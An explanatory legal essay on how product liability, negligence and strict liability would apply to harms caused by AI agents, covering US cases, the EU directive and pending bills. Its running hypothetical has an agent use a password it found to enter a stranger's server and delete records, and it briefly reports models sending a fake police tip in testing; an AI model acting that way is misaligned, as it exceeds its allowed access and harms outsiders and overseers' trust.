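A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent, so liability for these defects really is strict. A product has a design defect when the design itself is unsafe, even if every unit matches it. It has a warning defect when the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

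An agent's error most resembles a design defect, because every copy runs the same trained model. The copy that deleted the records was identical to the copies that worked properly.

A victim's lawyer would rather call the agent's failure a manufacturing defect, but the label fits poorly. The argument for it is that an agent that harms an outsider once in 500,000 tasks is statistically like a bottling plant that cracks one bottle in 500,000. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court wrote that a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the manufacturer's "intended result", and no developer intends its agent to delete a stranger's records. But an inspector could find the crack in the bottle, whereas the agent that failed has no flaw that the other copies lack, because the chance of failure is part of the model they all share. If any unwanted result counted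 as a manufacturing defect, carmakers would have to pay whenever a car skidded, and AI developers would have to pay for nearly every accident.

Agents can still have manufacturing defects. If an installation error left the permission check switched off in one customer's copy, that copy would differ from the design, and the developer would be liable no matter how carefully it had supervised the installation.

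The agent may also have a warning defect if the developer did not tell customers that it will use any password it finds. The company that lost its records would never have seen such a warning, but the customer could have read it and removed the old password from its maintenance notes. The company would have to show that the customer would probably have done so.

### Two tests of a defective design

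Under the consumer expectations test, which American courts took from a 1965 summary of the law, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adopts a version of this test in which the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

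States disagree about which test to use. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the 1998 version in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer expectations test. California lets victims use either test. If a victim there shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The company in the example would have a strong claim under the consumer expectations test. A customer who asks an agent to restore a booking service doesn't expect it to log in to another business's server and delete the records there. The company wouldn't need to identify a better design, and it might win even if the developer had installed the permission check.

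However, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Most people know that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but few know how its wheel assembly should behave in a collision. A court might decide that an agent's choice of actions is too technical for jurors to judge from experience, although they seem able to judge whether an agent should delete a stranger's files.

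Consumer expectations also change in a way that hurts victims. News reports about rogue agents make the harm more foreseeable, which helps a victim who sues in negligence. But the reports also lead consumers to expect less of agents, so a developer could argue that misbehavior no longer surprises anyone. The expectations that count are also traditionally those of the product's users, who have accepted some risk in return for its benefits, and not those of strangers, who expect an agent to leave their servers alone.

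Under the risk-utility test, the permission check is the alternative design. It prevents harm worth twice its cost, so an agent without it is defective and the developer pays. Once the developer installs the check, a later victim has to propose a further improvement. Requiring human approval of every outside action would cost far more than the harm it prevented, so leaving it out doesn't make the agent defective, and the victim of the one accident a year that remains recovers nothing from the developer.

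| Test | Agent without the permission check | Agent with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| Risk-utility | Developer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| Consumer expectations | Developer probably pays | Developer may still have to pay |

The risk-utility test gives the same answers as the Hand formula because it uses the same figures. A victim who proves that a safer design was worth its cost has nearly proved that the developer was careless to omit it. Many lawyers therefore regard "strict" liability for designs as negligence under another name.

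Product liability can still apply to parties who weren't negligent. Suppose careful testing had suggested one accident in ten years, so the check didn't seem worth its cost, but the true rate turned out to be two a year. The developer wasn't negligent, and under the 1998 test the agent probably wasn't defective either, because only foreseeable risks count. But some courts have judged designs by what people know at the time of the trial. By that standard the agent was defective, and the developer must pay despite having done nothing wrong. In most states, a shop or distributor that sold the defective product can also be liable, even if it had no part in the design.

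The need for an alternative design will also tend to make victims blame the software around the model rather than its training, even when the training is the real cause. A permission check, for example, sits outside the model, so an expert can add it to a copy of the agent and show what would have happened. Showing that different training would have prevented the accident is much harder, because retraining changes many behaviours at once and the new model might have made some other mistake.

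### How American courts have treated AI software

All of this assumes an agent is a product. The 1965 summary lists tangible products such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and software companies have often argued that they provide a service rather than a product.

The leading American decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed.

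Conway ruled that the app was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, as distinct from the content of its conversations. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, which is one reason product liability claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons have failed. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms, all of which Conway treated as design choices. A Florida trial court had reasoned similarly about Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit somebody.

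Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to the model inside the app. A developer whose model runs inside another company's agent could face a similar claim.

An agent that acts fits this reasoning better than a chatbot does. The company in the example is complaining about a deletion, not about anything it read, so the developer couldn't argue that the claim is about ideas. The developer could still argue that it provides a service, since the agent may run on the developer's computers and customers may pay by the task. But Character Technologies also provided its app online, and the court didn't dismiss the claim against it on that ground.

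Conway's ruling assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the claims could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as a sign that courts are extending their focus on design from social media cases to standalone AI. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thinks such lawsuits could conceivably destroy the AI industry.

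Lawsuits over driving software have gone further. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the defective design and inadequate warnings of Tesla's Autopilot contributed to a fatal crash in 2019. Jurors put a third of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and treats an AI developer as its manufacturer. The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text excluded products arriving on that day, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its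 own product is liable for the software's defects.

The company that lost its records would recover nothing under the directive, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim compensation. Even a self-employed plumber couldn't claim for lost customer records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for lost money. Consumers do gain a new right to claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), so someone whose family photos an agent deleted could recover the cost of restoring them, though there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists.

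The result changes if the accident injures a person. Suppose the server belonged to a clinic and the agent deleted a patient's allergy record. A doctor then prescribed her a drug that left her disabled, at a cost of $1 million in care and lost earnings. The clinic still can't claim for its records, but the patient can claim for everything she lost.

The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses of the product, the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, its ability to keep learning, legal safety requirements and any recalls. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected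 behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The definition doesn't require the patient to identify an alternative design, and the list of circumstances doesn't include the manufacturer's care.

The developer's safety records matter mainly as evidence for the injured person. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The developer may also have to compile new documents or present existing ones in a form that outsiders can understand. The court will presume that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose what it is required to, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

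If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the directive also requires her to show only that they are likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. But it can't reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the clinic kept no backups, because a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

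### When nobody could have found the defect

The developer has one defence that resembles an argument about care. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The court applies the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. If the developer still controls the agent after the sale, for example through updates, the court also counts knowledge that emerged during that time. A developer that keeps running an agent after researchers have described its flaw will therefore struggle to use the defence.

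The defence probably wouldn't help the careful developer in the example either. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than a hundred patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test that could identify the infected bags. The High Court, applying the 1985 directive, held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the suppliers could have avoided the infections. It rejected the defence because the defence covered only unknown risks, and this risk was known.

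A developer that has estimated how often its agent alters a stranger's server is in much the same position. On this reading, the patient wins even if the developer installed the permission check and took every other precaution worth its cost.

In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another English judge read the same 1985 wording differently. A patient's artificial hip had fractured. The High Court held that judges could consider whether the manufacturer could have avoided the risk and whether the product's benefits justified it, and found that the hip wasn't defective. A court following this approach might accept a developer's argument that no affordable version of the agent was safer. The new directive keeps the central phrase about entitlement to safety, so European courts will have to choose between a test that makes careful developers pay for residual risk and one closer to the American risk-utility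 test.

Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. None of these exceptions is specific to AI, so Finland's general exclusion matters most to agent developers.

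Many countries will miss the deadline. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states with the directive in national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament scheduled a vote for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week confirmed that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria had no government bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

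The delay can hurt victims, because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, the patient would have to rely on the old rules, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

Businesses that lose data will still depend on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove for both companies and individuals, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament again called for liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding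 phone charger, where everyone accepts that the manufacturer should pay. If an agent burned down somebody's house, the new product liability rules would already cover it. The larger gap is for victims like the company in the example, and the AI Act doesn't fill it because it regulates developers without giving victims a general right to compensation.

### Two American proposals

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would create a federal product liability law for AI. Their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product.

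A deployer would face the same liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue in federal court. Contracts could not unreasonably limit liability, and states could pass stronger protections.

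The bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, so the company in the example would have a better chance than in Europe. The company would still need to show a defect, and the permission check could defeat its claim, as it does under the ordinary risk-utility test. The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

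The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a bill for state legislatures to adopt. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would designate general-purpose models as products if they could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure when operating without meaningful human control. The developer would be treated as the manufacturer and couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This restriction is broader than California's ban on blaming the AI.

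The bill keeps the existing kinds of defect but gives courts a long list of factors to consider. Some concern the product, such as whether a person could have stopped the harmful action in time. A control that is impractical to use doesn't protect the developer, which would count against the company whose employee approved 400 actions in an hour. Other factors concern the developer's conduct, including whether it documented its risk assessments, tested the model with independent experts and tested it again after major changes. Developers would have to keep their records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

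These conduct factors make defect partly a question about the safety process. If two companies sold identical agents but only one had tested its agent properly before release, a court judging the product alone would have to call both defective or neither. Under the bill, the untested agent could be defective and the tested one not, even though a stranger faces the same danger from each. That usefully gives developers a reason to test, but negligence law does too. The difference is that a good process would not guarantee a win under the bill, since neither following the state of the art nor complying with regulations would by itself defeat a claim.

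### When the product is safer than a person

Self-driving cars raise a further difficulty, because they can cause injuries and still be much safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). A cyclist injured by one of these cars may want to argue that the crash proves a defect.

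Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts should judge a self-driving car's design by its performance across the whole fleet. Every car in a fleet runs the same driving software, so its behaviour on the road is a feature of the design, and even well-designed cars will sometimes crash. In his view, a manufacturer that has tested the cars thoroughly and warned about the remaining risk has done what product liability requires. He proposed that a car at least twice as safe as a conventional one should count as reasonably safe, though the manufacturer would still be liable if the software malfunctioned. Waymo's cars would pass his test easily. Holding the company liable for all 18 crashes could make its rides more expensive and leave more people with human drivers, who crash more often.

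A human driver isn't an alternative design, which is a problem for this argument. The risk-utility test compares a product with a better version of itself. If a cheap software update would have prevented two of the 18 crashes, the victims of those two have a good claim, even though the fleet avoided 82 other crashes. A seat belt that has saved thousands of lives is still defective if its buckle springs open and the maker could easily have fixed it.

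A product with a good average safety record can also have a specific weakness. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. If someone had been, the relevant question would have been how the cars handle closures, and their record on ordinary streets would have done little to answer it. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

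An earlier accident involved the same problem. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a rival company. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Cruise's overall crash rate had no bearing on whether it could have programmed that response better.

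Geistfeld is right that one crash doesn't prove a defect, since any design will have some crashes. But the comparison with human drivers is a much weaker defense once the victim identifies a practical improvement that would have prevented the crash. It is also weaker where courts use consumer expectations, because passengers and pedestrians may expect a car not to drag somebody along the road, whatever its average safety record.

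Most agents can't even be compared with a reliable human record, because nobody counts how often technicians delete strangers' files. Suppose technicians cause five such accidents per million repairs. The agent in the example causes two per million tasks, so it is 60% safer than the people it replaces. It is still defective without the permission check, which would prevent one of those two accidents for half what the accident costs. With the check, the agent is 80% safer than a technician. The victim of the remaining accident would probably lose a risk-utility case, though a patient in Europe might still win.

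## Liability without fault

Even with the permission check, the agent in the invented example causes about $1 million of harm a year, and its victims probably can't recover that money in negligence or under the risk-utility test. Strict liability would make the developer pay. Courts already impose such liability on people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, keep dangerous animals or employ others, but each of these rules only partly fits AI agents.

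### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule on dangerous activities goes back to an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule, anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for that damage, at least if the use of the land is out of the ordinary.

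American courts developed this into a rule for activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) adds that courts consider how valuable the activity is to society.

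The requirement that care can't remove the risk is an important limit on liability without fault. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. The railway wanted the chemical's shipper to pay without proof of fault, but Judge Richard Posner refused because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

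An agent that repairs servers meets some of these conditions, since its developer can't remove the risk by taking care. But one $1 million accident in a million tasks is hardly what courts mean by a highly significant risk, and lost records may not count as physical harm. Using agents is also becoming common, and the rule doesn't cover common activities, however much damage they do. According to Weil and colleagues, vehicle collisions kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, yet driving is not abnormally dangerous in the legal sense.

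Training the most capable models is a better candidate for strict liability, because only a few companies do it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it could conceivably qualify if AI systems became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. They also pointed to two obstacles. Courts rarely add to the list of dangerous activities, and they usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its control. The second obstacle is smaller for a developer that runs the agent on its own computers and can switch it off than for one that lets anybody download the model, although the latter may be creating the greater danger.

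### Dangerous animals

Animals are in one way the closest old comparison to AI agents, since they also act without instructions. The owner of a tiger is liable for any injury that results from the dangers typical of tigers, no matter how strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule, the owner of a dog is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is unusually dangerous, for example because it has bitten someone. Many American states have since passed stricter laws on dog bites.

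Most agents resemble dogs more than tigers, because they are common and usually harmless. Suppose a developer learns from its logs that its agent has twice used passwords it happened to find. If agents were treated like dogs, the developer would have to pay for the next such accident even if it had since taken every sensible precaution. That seems fair, but it gives developers a reason not to read their logs, which is the problem Ramakrishnan sees in liability generally.

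The comparison also suggests a different defendant. The law holds a dog's keeper responsible for its bites, while a breeder who sold the dog carefully is not strictly liable for them. A court that followed the analogy might therefore hold the customer who ran the agent liable.

### Employers and employees

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents that act on behalf of their designers or users.

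This is probably the best fit of the three. If a human technician working for the customer had logged in to the wrong company's server and deleted its records, a court would very likely call that careless. A technician who is usually careful is still negligent on the day their attention slips. The technician's employer would pay the $1 million, and its records of good training would be no defence. So companies already bear much of the risk that their staff will make mistakes despite good training. If no similar rule applies to agents, a company can shed that risk by replacing the technician with software, even if the software makes the same mistakes.

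An employer can also be liable when an employee does something bizarre. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, which let in water. The ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. Nobody had told him to touch the wheels and he gained nothing by it, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of its operations. A court could likewise treat an AI agent's use of an old password to finish a repair as a characteristic risk of the deployer's operations.

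An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a wrong by breaching a duty owed to the victim. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no legal duties, so on a strict reading it commits no wrong for which the company could be liable.

Legal scholars have suggested two ways around this, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls the actual approach and the fictive approach. Under the actual approach, the law would impose real duties on agents without giving them any rights, so a court could find that the agent itself had broken the law. Under the fictive approach, a court would find a violation if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. In a paper summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay similarly argue that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to a company without treating the agent as a person.

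The fictive approach seems enough for compensation, because the agent has no money and the victim gains nothing from a finding that the agent breached a duty of its own. The approach still requires deciding what a careful human would have done in the agent's place. This is easy when the harm is a deleted server, but harder when the agent was doing work that no human could do at the same speed or scale.

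### What strict liability changes in the example

The developer takes the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence, provided that courts apply the negligence rule correctly. It installs the permission check but doesn't require human approval of every action. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining accidents, so its yearly cost rises from $0.5 million to $1.5 million.

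The choice between negligence and strict liability can determine whether the service exists. Suppose the agent is worth $0.8 million a year to the developer and its customers together, after they have paid for the check and all other running costs. Under negligence, they continue the service because strangers bear the $1 million annual loss. Under strict liability, they would bear that loss themselves and end up $0.2 million worse off each year, so they stop. Stopping is better here because the loss to strangers exceeds the value of the service.

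The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts in negligence cases examine how carefully someone did something, but seldom whether they should have done it so often or at all. A driver who obeys every rule can therefore make pointless trips without having to pay for pedestrians' injuries. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for the expected harm of each trip. In the example, the expected harm is $1 per task, so customers would stop sending the agent tasks worth less than $1 to them.

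As Ramakrishnan stresses, the argument is weaker when the agent benefits outsiders as well as harming them. If its repairs also save other businesses $0.5 million a year in lost sales, the $0.8 million service is worth keeping, but strict liability still ends it.

| Value to developer and customers | Benefit to outsiders | Harm to outsiders | Net effect | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
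|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | None | $1 million | –$0.2 million | Continues | Stops |
| $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | +$0.3 million | Continues | Stops |
| $5 million | None | $1 million | +$4 million | Continues | Continues |

A government could subsidize the service in the second row to keep it running, which would spread the cost over everyone who benefits instead of leaving it with whichever company the agent harms. But legislatures rarely design subsidies so precisely, and many other businesses that benefit people who never pay them get no subsidy.

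Shavell showed that strict liability has a matching flaw on the victim's side. If the developer always pays, the companies it might harm have less reason to think about how much valuable data they expose to the internet. Courts can reduce an award when a victim was careless about backups, but they can't easily judge whether it should have put so many records online. The flaw matters less for agents than for cars and pedestrians, because most companies can't avoid having servers.

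### The case for making developers pay

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares advanced AI with blasting and storing explosives, which remain highly risky even with safeguards in place. Agents also carry some risk after precautions, but so do ladders, so the argument depends on how much risk remains. For the server agent it comes to $1 per task, which matters little if a typical task is worth $50. The remaining risk is much less certain for the most capable models. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, and newer models may not have the same limits. The premise that high risk remains after precautions is therefore weak for today's ordinary business agents and stronger for later models.

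Supporters also argue that developers know most about the danger. This is largely true of the model itself, though a customer knows more about its own network and the victim more about its own backups. Developers' knowledge matters because a negligence court can only punish the omission of a precaution that somebody thinks of. The partial review of risky actions, for example, prevents $0.5 million of harm for $0.3 million. If no expert outside the company has thought of it, a developer that ignores it will win every negligence case. Under strict liability, the same developer saves $0.2 million a year by finding and adopting it. The claim that both rules produce the same precautions holds only if courts know about all of them, and the strongest argument for strict liability is that they won't with a technology this new.

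Negligence or a defect is also hard to prove when outsiders can't see the relevant choices made inside a few laboratories. The institute calls this burden impossible, which is too strong, since courts can order disclosure, and judges and juries have long decided cases about chainsaw design and complex medicine with the help of experts. But experts are expensive. If proving fault costs $400,000, the owner of the $1 million records may think it worthwhile, while someone who lost $80,000 will give up even with an excellent case, so for smaller losses the practical choice is often between strict liability and no liability.

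Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the agent caused the loss, which can be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that an AI was involved, let alone which one.

Finally, supporters say that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it. The developer profits, and so do its customers, who get cheaper repairs. Strict liability can make both pay, because the developer can pass the cost on in its prices.

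### Doubts from within AI safety

In 2024 some people working on AI safety urged their colleagues to stop campaigning for strict liability and to work out specific legal duties for developers instead. They thought it unfair to make a developer pay for harm regardless of the steps it had taken to prevent it, since nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They drew a comparison with indirect discrimination, where most legal systems let the accused justify a practice before deciding on liability.

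The fairness argument is less convincing when the victim is considered. Someone has to bear the $1 million, and if a careful developer shouldn't, it is hard to see why an equally careful victim should. The discrimination comparison doesn't help much either, because a finding of discrimination condemns the defendant, while strict liability can require payment for an accident without condemning anyone.

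Their doubts about the analogies are more convincing. Everyone could see the harm that dynamite and escaped animals did, whereas experts disagreed about whether advanced AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. The incidents of summer 2026 have weakened this objection for hacking by agents, but not for mass casualties, which worry supporters of strict liability most.

The critics preferred to keep the fault requirement but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer would have to show it had been careful. Airlines already face a mixture of the two rules. The Montreal Convention makes an airline strictly liable for a passenger's injury or death in an accident on an international flight, up to roughly $200,000. Above that, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it wasn't negligent. Under a similar rule for agents, people with small losses wouldn't have to argue about fault, but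 the company in the example would recover only the first $200,000 from a careful developer.

Another worry is that strict liability gives less reward for visible care. A company with an excellent safety process would pay for an accident just as a reckless one would, but it would have fewer accidents and so pay less overall. It would lose the reward for looking careful, including for any paperwork that doesn't prevent accidents. A safety process whose benefits take ten years to appear is harder to defend to shareholders by pointing to lower damages, so audits and regulation would still have a role.

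### Losses too large to pay

Like negligence, strict liability is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair. Strict liability could also encourage companies to put risky agents into subsidiaries with few assets.

Insurers can pay for independent accidents out of the premiums of customers who had none. But Weil and colleagues warn that AI failures may be correlated, because many businesses will build on the same few models and one fault could affect them all at once. They also think some disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than anyone can insure.

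Their answer, which Gabriel Weil has also developed in his own work, is to expand punitive damages. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, to make up for the damages nobody could collect after an actual disaster. The company would not need to have acted maliciously.

In the earlier example, a $50 billion payment network disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and the developer could pay only $1 billion of the damage. Suppose the same weakness causes minor incidents 1,000 times as often, or about once in ten years. A court would divide the $49 billion the developer could not pay by 1,000 and add the resulting $49 million to the award in each minor case.

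The extra damages would cost the developer $4.9 million a year on average. Human approval costs $3 million a year and would now save about $3.7 million in punitive damages alone, so the developer would pay for it in advance instead of going bankrupt after the disaster.

The right sum depends on the ratio of minor incidents to disasters, which nobody knows. If the true ratio were 100 rather than 1,000, the sum would be $490 million. The system would not cover a disaster that came without warning, and it would give developers another reason to keep near misses quiet. It also raises a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If the minor incident did $1 million of damage, the award would be 49 times the compensation. Legislation might help by stating that the extra sum is a charge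 for risk, not a punishment for misconduct, but companies would certainly challenge it.

### Bills in Congress and the states

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide whether the *Restatement*'s conditions are met. It covers general-purpose models capable of catastrophic harm from developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run.

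The developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill allows deaths, injuries and property damage to be added up over twelve months. So the company that lost $1 million of records would normally recover nothing, but it might recover something if the same developer's models caused more than $1 billion of damage to others that year. Illinois's failed safe harbour would have had the opposite effect, because a developer could have avoided liability once property damage reached $1 billion.

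Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could seek contributions from the others. Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would be exempt from the new liability, though not from existing law. A developer couldn't use contracts to pass its liability to them or to force victims into arbitration. It also couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

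For models that anyone can download, the bill makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The general rule doesn't include those limits, so a court would have to decide whether they narrow it for these models. If they do, a developer could reduce its liability by giving up control of its model, which the drafters presumably didn't want.

The bill also does not require insurance. Victims of a $50 billion disaster would have a clear right to compensation, but the company liable might be able to pay only 2% of the damages.

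A proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, could help ordinary victims more. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to her press release, which Targeted News Service carried. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc wrote that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under the act as Stanciuc describes it, the careful developer in the example would have to pay the company whose records its agent destroyed.

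Two state bills use the fictive approach to avoid the obstacle in vicarious liability. Rhode Island's *H 8052* (2026) would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, when its AI system caused injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. New York's *A. 8833* would apply the same test but protect only people who weren't using the model. Both bills exclude defamation.

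These bills would make the developer pay for the deleted server, since a careful technician would have checked whose it was. But if the unrelated company had mislabelled its server as the customer's, a careful technician might have deleted the records too, and the developer would owe nothing. This rule is close to the one for employees, and it seems easier to defend than one that makes the developer pay for every loss its agent contributes to.

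The Trump administration also favours liability, but for a different reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

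Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability. Existing law mostly requires fault or a defect, so it doesn't make creators liable for everything they build. The administration's position is also hard to square with a federal framework that, according to The Fulcrum, would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools and asks Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. By contrast, the Institute for Law & AI had told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. If a government relies on lawsuits instead of regulation, it has to make sure that victims can win them.

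### Paying victims without naming a wrongdoer

Legislators could also separate compensation from lawsuits. The simplest step is to make insurance compulsory, but ordinary liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes. If negligence remains the rule, a careful developer owes nothing, so its insurer pays nothing and the stranger is no better off. Compulsory insurance would help in the example only if it were combined with strict liability, or if the policy paid injured strangers directly regardless of fault, as some American states require motor insurance to do for pedestrians.

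Weil and colleagues expect insurers to encourage safety by charging less to companies that meet recognised standards. To do that, insurers need records of past losses and near misses. As long as estimates of the accident rate can be wrong by a factor of ten, a fair premium in the example could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $10 million. A law requiring insurance would therefore also have to require incident reporting and set a minimum amount of cover that insurers were willing to sell.

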